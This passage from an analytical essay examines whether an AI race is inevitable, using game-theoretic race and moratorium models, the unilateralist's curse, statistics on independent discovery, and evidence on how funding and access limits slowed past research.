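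Verification can help even when the risk is too low for trust to work. At a risk of 2 per cent, racing in secret is worth 7.8, compared with 6 for holding back. If inspectors catch the cheat early, however, the rival joins the race and the cheat can expect only 1.9. Holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 31 per cent. Inspection does not have to be perfect, though the detection rate needed rises with the value of winning.

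The claim that racing is always the best response to a racing rival depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. But a second racer can add danger, because each cuts corners to beat the other. If one racer creates a 5 per cent risk and two create a risk of more than about 6.8 per cent, a state does better to hold back even while its rival races.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a real race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would be a trust dilemma of this kind and not a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the belief of racing advocates that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. They reason that a larger advantage would bring a higher risk of catastrophe. For the advantage to be decisive, the system's abilities would have to grow too fast for rivals to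 catch up, and its makers would be most likely to lose control of it during such rapid growth. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the system coming might also attack the data centres first.

This is a good answer to someone who wants to race because the winner would take everything, but a weaker one to someone who expects a moderate advantage and a moderate risk. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But frontier companies currently sell their most capable models to ordinary businesses, which makes such a project hard to separate from civilian AI.

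The United States and China may not be in such a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. American politicians talk as if it were. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can do as much damage as a correct one, because if American leaders race on that belief, they give China a reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

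### How fast, and how carefully

Another family of models assumes a race and is used to study how careful the racers will be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best known of these, in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

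A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and another team's success.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

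The chance of disaster is different when teams know more. These figures come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

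Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher μ, which makes skill count for more than cutting corners. Extra teams usually raise it. The risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. Verification could therefore raise the risk if it reveals how capable a state is. Inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether the state is keeping an agreement, though in practice it may be hard to report compliance without revealing capability.

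The model cannot show that a race is unavoidable, because it assumes that every team takes part and that one of them builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than they would be under rivalry alone, but they do not model such an agreement. Their model also never treats a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory (e = 1). A government that feared human extinction more than defeat would be more cautious than any team in the model.

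### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both of these assumptions. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and catastrophe can be much worse than losing. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 per cent, whereas a winner that paused builds a safe system. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

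The result depends mainly on C, the cost of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and, when the winner takes all, losing to a safe rival is worth 0. C therefore measures how far catastrophe lies below losing, compared with how far winning lies above it. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Mutual pause is stable from | Pausing pays even if the rival races from |
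|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, little uncertainty | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

In each row, the states race below the lower threshold and are in a trust dilemma between the two thresholds. Above the higher threshold, each state pauses without needing any assurance about the other. Many people would put human extinction far above 8.9 on this scale, and at that value a state in the model does best to pause unilaterally.

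The results change when one state is far enough ahead to win about 95 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. On the first row's assumptions, the leader does best to pause at any positive C, since it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The laggard does best to race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.9, because it has little chance of winning without cutting corners. The leader's decision to pause may therefore not be enough to make the laggard pause too.

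A "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a halt. When both states pause, one of them still safely builds superintelligence. When one pauses and an equally capable rival races, the paused state still wins about 18 per cent of the time on the first row's assumptions. The case for pausing unilaterally depends on that chance of winning. If a paused state could never beat a racing rival, its pause would not make the world any safer, and racing would always be the best reply to racing, as in the worked example. A mutual pause would still be stable from a C of about 2.3, provided that it ended in a safe system for one side or the other.

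So the model is mainly evidence about slowing down or pausing until safety improves. It provides little evidence about renunciation, in which nobody would ever win the prize.

### Where the payoffs come from

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models. In the worked example, the threshold is 3.6 per cent because the loss from a catastrophe was set at 100. A leader who set the loss at 20 would hold back only if the risk exceeded 13 per cent, while one who set it at 1,000 would hold back at any risk above 0.4 per cent. Someone who wants to show that a race is inevitable, or that a moratorium is rational, can usually find payoffs that produce that result.

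Roussel and colleagues at least give a source for their 15 per cent, which they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But these are opinions about an event that has never happened. With a risk of 5 per cent and the other assumptions of the first row unchanged, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were at least 2.9.

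They also argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Researchers and voters seem worried, but neither group decides whether a state races. The trend among the leaders who do decide is much less clear, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

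Treating a state as a single player hides another difficulty. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also has to win an election every four years, which rewards it for quick results. The simplification can also make a slowdown look harder than it is. A government can pass a law that binds all the rival laboratories in its country, which would end their dilemma without requiring them to trust one another. States have no such authority over them, so a model of two states is a poor guide to what one state can do about its own companies.

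The models can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In the worked example, rivals compete for a valuable prize, yet mutual restraint is stable once the danger is high enough. The common argument that a race is inevitable because rivals exist and winning is valuable therefore needs a further premise, such as that leaders do not believe in the danger or cannot check on each other.

### The unilateralist's curse

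Agreements get more fragile as more parties become able to break them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this is true even when everyone means well. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

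In the paper's model, each of N people can take an action that would affect everyone. All want the common good, and each judges independently whether the action would serve it. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The outcome depends on the most optimistic person's judgment, so the group acts too often even if its members are right on average.

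The same formula applies to a pause in AI development. If each of ten actors has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the pause in any year, the chance that at least one does so within the year is 65 per cent. With three actors it is 27 per cent. Over five years the chances rise to 99.5 and 79 per cent respectively. For a five-year pause among ten actors to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting, each actor's yearly chance of breaking it would have to be about 0.2 per cent.

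These figures could be too pessimistic for several reasons. They assume that the actors decide independently. If all the actors relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the yearly chance of a defection would be 10 per cent, however many there were. Penalties and inspections would lower each actor's chance of defecting. An actor that defects may also fail. Austin needed only to open a cage, but a company that resumed training frontier models would need a large data centre and months of work, and others might notice and respond.

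The people in the paper's model, however, are never selfish. A company that expects to profit by breaking a pause has an added motive, so it may be more likely to defect. The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block an agreement. If a treaty needs ten states to sign and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the treaty has about a 65 per cent chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence, hold a vote, or act alone only when the case seems much stronger than they would normally require. They admit that history does not clearly support this advice, because dissidents who ignored their contemporaries have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that admission to argue against treating unilateral action as a problem. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more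 memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some extra boldness helped. The two sides disagree about whether boldness is good on balance, but both can accept the formula and its conclusion that a pause is easier to keep while few actors can break it.

### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks did much to make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) quotes him telling the *New York Times* that he consoled himself for his part in developing it with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

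The excuse that someone else would have done the work is true when a replacement would do much the same thing at much the same time. It is often true for an engineer at a large AI company, since other qualified people want the job. It was less true for Hinton in the years when most AI researchers had given up on neural networks. Even then, his absence might have delayed the field only a little, because nobody could demonstrate what the networks could do until suitable chips existed.

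Somebody else may also take longer to build powerful AI, and the excuse that they will build it anyway doesn't account for how much longer. Suppose that several equally good laboratories work independently, that success comes to each at random, and that any one of them alone would need ten years on average. The average wait for the first success is then ten years divided by the number of laboratories.

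| Laboratories | Average wait for the first success | Extra delay if one drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 1.3 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 40 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 60 months | 60 months |

When ten laboratories compete, the first to drop out delays the system very little. Each later departure adds a longer delay than the one before, and if the last laboratory stops, nobody builds the system. The excuse is therefore most accurate for the first laboratory to leave and false for the last. The real delay would be shorter than in the table if the departing laboratory's staff and investors moved to its rivals, and longer if the rivals had depended on its published results or had been racing mainly to keep up with it.

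Some people treat the fact that someone else would do the work anyway as a reason to take part. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more enthusiasm. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning took no proper account of George's deepest commitments, and that what a person does himself matters to him, as well as what happens.

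Founders of AI companies who worry about safety argue similarly that careful people should be at the frontier because careless people will be there anyway. But a new company adds a competitor, while George only fills a post that somebody else would have filled. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when no team knows anyone's capability and μ and e are both 1, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 80 per cent. A founder would have to be much more careful than the other teams, or persuade them to be more careful, to offset that increase.

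Even if rivals would build a dangerous technology anyway, that may not excuse a laboratory for building it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. If ten laboratories build something dangerous, each may be right that the other nine would have built it anyway, but all ten are still responsible for what they did together.

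A company that keeps building only because its rivals would continue without it has an excuse for not stopping alone, but no reason to oppose an enforceable agreement under which they all stop.

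## How often discoveries are made independently

Independent discoveries are those that two or more parties make without knowing of each other. Counting them is the closest we can get to testing whether somebody else would have done a particular laboratory's work if that laboratory had not existed. If rivals are usually close behind, stopping one team delays the discovery only a little.

### Lists of duplicates

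In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five people with a claim to inventing the steamboat and six with a claim to inventing the electric railway.

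The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's 1961 argument that duplication is the normal pattern in science and that a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. Merton thought that most single discoveries would have had a second discoverer if news of the first had not stopped everyone else. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, recalled dropping a set of questions after he saw other authors following the same line.

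The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton also pointed to scientists' concern for priority. They hurry into print because they expect a rival to publish first. But they may overestimate the risk. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, asked 822 structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, how likely a competitor was to beat them between submission and publication. The average answer was 27 per cent, while the chance estimated from the field's records was about 3 per cent.

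Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. Writers who cite Merton to argue that discoveries are inevitable tend to leave out the investigators' attention, which is the condition governments can most easily change. Kelly, for example, quotes the sentence only as far as the tools.

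Merton did not conclude that individuals don't matter. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls a magazine article in which Merton offered a "broader view" than the theory that genius is superfluous. According to Kelly, the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30 sets of simultaneous discoveries. Somebody else also made each of those discoveries, but without Kelvin, one fewer person would have been working on each problem.

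### What chance would produce

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of this kind into a set of 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts roughly followed a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide. If μ is the average number of times people make a given discovery, the share of possible discoveries they make exactly k times is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!.

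In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price explained the idea with a tree bearing 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one. Some apples will get several hands, and many will get none. With an average of one hand per apple, the formula gives the shares below, next to Merton's 264 cases.

| Discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Expected among 264 duplicates | Merton's count |
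|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | | |
| 1 | 36.8% | | |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.1% | 1 | 11 |

If people make each possible discovery once on average, they miss 37 per cent of them. They make the other 63 per cent, and 42 per cent of those more than once. A historian who saw only the successes would find many duplicates and might never suspect how much people had missed.

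Kelly thinks Simonton's curve supports inevitability, because it suggests that the discoverers were interchangeable. But for people to make 95 per cent of possible discoveries, each possible discovery would need about three discoverers on average, and cases with three discoverers would then be as common as cases with two. In Merton's collection, cases with two are three and a half times as common as cases with three. Simonton preferred chance to inevitability as an explanation.

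The 37 per cent is inferred from the model, since missed discoveries can't be counted. It also doesn't refer to a specific period, so people may make a missed discovery later. The model assumes that every discovery has the same chance of being made, which is probably wrong. Merton found eleven cases with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts about one such case. We would expect this excess if a few problems attract far more people than the rest.

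### Counting every project

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected only duplicate discoveries, so their lists cannot show what fraction of all discoveries are duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that started from a whole population of projects, and in most of them duplication was rare.

Hill and Stein have the best data. Journals require structural biologists to deposit a structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive usually keeps the deposit secret for two to six months, until the paper comes out. If a second team deposits the same structure during that time, the two teams almost certainly worked independently, and the archive has a record of the second team's work even if that team never publishes. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving about 5 per cent of the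 projects. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one discoverer. That figure is lower partly because a race involves at least two projects but only one protein.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American scientists in 1966. Clancy and Kelly give slightly different figures from his survey, but in both accounts just over 60 per cent said that somebody had anticipated their work at least once. That seems to support Merton, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average, which makes the risk about 2.5 per cent per project. The two results are compatible, because a scientist who runs that risk on 40 projects has a 64 per cent chance of being anticipated at least once.

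Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine, a field that applies evolutionary theory to disease. Of the 3,488 terms that entered the field between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use, 5.6 per cent appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks this figure overstates the rate of independent discovery, since the same author may have written both papers, and he considers 2 to 3 per cent plausible here too.

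Other methods give much lower rates. Michaël Bikard searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together, which happens when two teams share the credit for a finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or less than 0.04 per cent. But the true rate must be higher, because his method could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and enough of the citing papers were available in full.

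Duplication seems even rarer among patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent, not the first to apply, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy compares with 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02 per cent. Kelly cites a study of such disputes by the economist Adam Jaffe, which found that in 70 per cent of them both sides could prove that they had a working model within a year of each other. Jaffe called near-simultaneous invention a regular feature of innovation, but his study covered only disputes, so it doesn't measure how often rivals arrive at the same invention.

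Clancy also estimates how often people reinvent patented inventions. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. He estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections were serious enough to block the application, which implies that people reinvented no more than 8 per cent of patented inventions over the following decade. He puts little weight on this figure, because some applicants may have copied the patented invention, while other people who could have reinvented it looked up the patent and gave up.

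### Why the rates differ so much

That last difficulty affects every count. Once a team publishes, its rivals have little reason to finish, and anyone who reaches the same result later has only confirmed it. Fewer people therefore make a discovery than would have if nobody had published first. Around 2000 the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted the patent. One study found that the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones then fell by 5 to 15 per cent, presumably because inventors learned sooner that somebody was ahead of them.

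Hill and Stein avoid part of the problem, since the rival teams they studied could not see each other's deposits. But they count a race only if both teams finished within a few months of each other. Their main figures would leave out a team that was a year behind, although that team would matter a great deal to anyone asking what would have happened without the winner.

The rates also depend on what counts as the same discovery. A protein has one shape, so two teams that describe it have clearly found the same thing. Inventions like the steamboat are harder to match. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's put quite different machines under one name. As a rough illustration, the inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that thousands of people may think of using electricity for light, a tenth as many will imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a tenth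 of those will work out the details, and only one will persuade the world to buy it. The number of people who invented the light bulb therefore depends on which of these steps counts as inventing it.

Kelly's best example is the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, kept apart by secrecy, derived it independently during the Second World War. But the teams were not equally able to use it. They wrote it differently and emphasised different factors. Four treated it as mere theory, and only two built it into their experiments. One of those two teams went on to make the bomb.

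Important discoveries also attract more competitors. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on structures that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that central discoveries have many backup discoverers, while peripheral ones have few. He thinks discoveries are most easily lost when nobody recognises their importance beforehand, because few people are looking for them.

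### From rediscovery to delay

Suppose a team abandons a project, and each year there is a fixed chance that somebody else completes it. The table shows how likely the result is to remain unknown, and how long it takes before the chance that somebody has found it reaches one half.

| Yearly chance that somebody else succeeds | Still unknown after 5 years | After 20 years | Even chance of discovery by |
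|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 86 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% | 1 year |

The lowest rate, about 0.8 per cent a year, comes from Clancy's figure of 8 per cent per decade for patents. He puts the rate for an ordinary scientific paper at 2 to 3 per cent a year, and concludes that if its authors had not written it, probably nobody else would have within twenty years. For an important paper he assumes 10 per cent a year, but only as an illustration.

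His rate for ordinary papers may be too low. Hill and Stein's 3 per cent is the chance of losing a race between submission and publication, a period that usually lasts only a few months. If it lasts four months and the risk is the same all year, the yearly chance is about 9 per cent, and the probability that a protein structure would still be unknown after twenty years falls from 54 per cent to 16 per cent. But existing tools were good enough to finish these projects, so the structures may have been easier to rediscover than most results.

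A delay that is short by these standards can still be long enough to matter for policy. Albert Einstein had competitors, and Kelly cites the biographer Walter Isaacson's guess that somebody else would have found relativity without him, but at least ten years later. Kelly treats this as proof that even the greatest scientist can get only a little ahead of others. But ten years is twenty times as long as the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter on AI requested.

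Frontier AI is probably much more crowded than protein research, because several companies with enormous budgets are pursuing the same goal with similar chips and methods. Jay Walker, an entrepreneur who ran a lab for producing patentable ideas, told Kelly that in a crowded area such as e-commerce, somebody had probably already thought of every simple tool. In games, others had anticipated about a third of his ideas. If AI is like e-commerce in this respect, stopping one company would delay a given advance by months.

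Recent experience seems to confirm this, but it is hard to interpret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but by releasing o1 it showed others that such a model was possible and worth building. So the four-month gap measures how fast DeepSeek could follow OpenAI, which may be much less time than it would have needed without OpenAI's example.

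All of these calculations assume that a single company withdraws, or a single country forbids the work, while everyone else continues. A moratorium on the whole field would lower the yearly chance of discovery itself. If a partly effective moratorium cut that chance from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the time needed to reach an even chance of discovery would rise from one year to about seven.

### Scientists cut off from each other

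Wars have occasionally cut scientists off from their rivals' work for long enough to show what they do without it. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. By comparing the titles of papers, they also found that the two sides had worked on similar subjects before the war, but that their subjects grew less similar every year until it ended. Some of this may have happened because the war gave each side different problems to solve.

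The Cold War lasted much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold made the Soviet Union strong in branches of mathematics where Americans did comparatively little. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American citations of Soviet work rose sharply after the Soviet collapse, but Clancy cautions that there is little sign that the quality of American mathematics was transformed. The Americans may have already heard of the most important Soviet results, or found them independently.

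The mathematicians' work diverged, while the wartime physicists, who were just as isolated, found the same formula. The physicists all wanted to know whether they could produce a chain reaction, whereas mathematicians choose from a much wider range of problems. Isolated people seem more likely to converge when they want the same practical result. The companies at the AI frontier fit that description well, but if this explanation is right, convergence depends on a shared aim as well as on nature.

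### Isolated societies

The evidence for convergence over longer periods is impressive. Kelly's favourite case is the blowgun, which people invented separately in South America and Southeast Asia. Hunters in both places poisoned their darts, carried them in quivers, and held the pipe with both hands near the mouth while moving the far end in small circles. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 innovations common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including slingshots, reed boats and counting boards. According to Kelly, people invented farming six separate times.

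Kelly also tried to measure convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations made independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in a region covering east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. For the 22 innovations that also appeared in the Americas, the correlation across all four regions was 0.85. Some of this similarity is unsurprising because some inventions depend on earlier ones, as weaving cloth depends on thread. But Kelly also finds regularities with no obvious cause, such as rock art always coming before sewing.

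Troeng's catalogue has the same limitation as Ogburn and Thomas's list. It includes only innovations that had appeared in at least three regions, so it excludes inventions that only one society made. Kelly's correlations therefore show that when societies made the same inventions, they made them in a similar order, but not what share of a society's inventions others will also make. Gunpowder, for example, seems to have spread to the rest of the world from China.

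Societies can also make the same discoveries in the same order but at very different times. People in the Middle East began farming more than 11,000 years ago, and people in eastern North America about 5,000 years ago. Since that gap is about 6,000 years, a shared order of discovery doesn't rule out a ten-year pause in AI development.

Barnett and colleagues claim that widely separated civilisations developed metallurgy, the wheel and writing independently. The wheel is a poor example, because ancient Mexico had it only on toys. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a history textbook, notes that Mesoamerica had no large animals such as horses or oxen, and that Andean societies did not use wheels before 1492 either. Writing is only a slightly better example, because the Inca ran a large empire with knotted cords instead. The Aztecs also had no iron, gunpowder or horses when Cortés arrived,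 which put them at a disadvantage in fighting him.

Determinists sometimes dismiss such differences by saying the societies were not really technological. Maas, in his essay *No True Scotland*, part of a 2026 series on contingency in the history of technology, compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by declaring that the counterexamples do not count. His own examples include Cahokia, a large and hierarchical society on the Mississippi that had no writing, and the stick charts that Pacific islanders used to learn navigation.

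Maas examines five ways of deciding which civilisations should count and finds fault with all of them. If a civilisation must have monuments, roads and a standing army, the claim that all civilisations develop these things is circular. Requiring impressive remains favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan rulers built a wooden tower at Peshawar that was taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning repeatedly set fire to it and none of it still stands. Counting only the most humane societies would exclude the inventions of oppressive ones, and counting only the most resilient would ignore states that fell to peoples with simpler technology.

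Maas thinks the most plausible test is whether a society's technology led towards the Industrial Revolution. Determinists can then say that every other path was a dead end. Maas replies that historians still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement mattered most in causing the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can yet say which earlier inventions were essential. He proposes counting all premodern societies as evidence, whether they converged or diverged, and then weighing each case on its merits.

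This is a sensible rule, and it makes it hard to defend the claim that most problems have only one efficient solution. But a determinist can accept the rule and still argue that competition has since removed most of the alternatives. Cahokia's people also do not seem to have considered and rejected writing, so their history shows that a complex society can do without a technology, but not that people can keep refusing one they know about. Deliberate refusals are better evidence of whether people can do that, and Maas has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology.

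## Measured effects of restricting research

When a government restricts a line of research and output falls, something else may have caused the fall. If output rises anyway, it might have risen faster without the restriction. Historians can only make a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but economists can sometimes estimate it if the restriction affected some researchers and spared similar ones.

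### Natural experiments

A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a funding ban, to compare affected research with similar unaffected research. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in the year before a ban and 120 in a later year, while a similar field without a ban goes from 100 to 200. The restricted field would probably have reached about 200 too, so the ban reduced its output by about 40 per cent, even though the field grew. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another.

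The method works only if the two fields were growing in much the same way before the restriction. The restriction has to come as a surprise, since scientists who expect it may change their plans early. The method also requires that few researchers move between the fields. A scientist who leaves the restricted field for the comparison field distorts the result twice, by reducing the first field's output and increasing the second's.

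### Limits on money

In 1998 James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them required destroying embryos, and Congress had barred federal money for such work since 1995, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company, Geron. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on stem-cell lines that already existed, but not on new ones. He did not restrict private or state funding.

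The policy gave scientists their first clear way to get federal grants for this research, so it was restrictive only compared with what they had hoped for. The Clinton administration had invited grant proposals in 2000 and had seemed ready to be more generous. The limit still mattered because mouse cells had contaminated most of the existing lines, making those lines of little use for treating patients.

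In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect by counting the papers published up to 2007 that cited any of the field's 16 founding papers. They compared American with foreign output, and did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and before 2001 the American share of follow-up papers was similar in each. The fields also used such different techniques that a laboratory could not easily switch between them.

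In 2001, American stem-cell output was 51 per cent below what the comparison predicted. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent. By 2007 the difference between the American and foreign rates was no longer statistically significant, but with only 16 founding papers, this does not prove a full recovery.

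The recovery came mostly from scientists who could find other funding or partners. Output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to normal, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept its stem-cell work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

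The timing of the first fall makes it less likely that Bush's rule caused it. Papers in this field appear six months to a year after a project starts, so most of those published in 2001 came from work that began before the rule was announced in August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant proposals on hold. This is plausible, but it means that they measured the effect of the rule together with the effect of scientists' fear of a stricter one. Part of the recovery may have happened because scientists learned that the rule was milder than they had feared.

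The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on adult and animal stem cells, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. If scientists had simply moved from human embryonic cells to adult and animal cells, the shortfall should have looked larger. American research on adult and animal cells may also have suffered, which is the kind of damage Polanyi meant by mutilating science. Alternatively, something other than Bush's policy may have held back American stem-cell research in general.

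American scientists' share of the field fell, while Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for it. But because the study measures American output against foreign output, it cannot show how much foreign scientists made up for the lost American work. The restrictions may have reduced research worldwide much less than they reduced it in the United States.

Controlling public funding works best as a way to restrict research when nobody else will pay for it. The American government used this method in 2014, when it paused funding for certain experiments on dangerous viruses. The same method would do little to slow frontier AI, because companies pay for most of that work.

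### Limits on access to knowledge

Scientists also need other people's results. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that the First World War drove the two sides' research apart and made some scientists much less productive. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of them in 1925. The boycott formally ended in 1926. In the early 1920s, a German chemistry journal still took about 100 days to reach Harvard's library, compared with 26 before the war.

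The war affected every field, so Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended heavily on enemy research with scientists who had not. They followed 8,734 people who held university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. American biochemists had relied on German research. Before the war, 32 per cent of their citations to the most important research were to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists.

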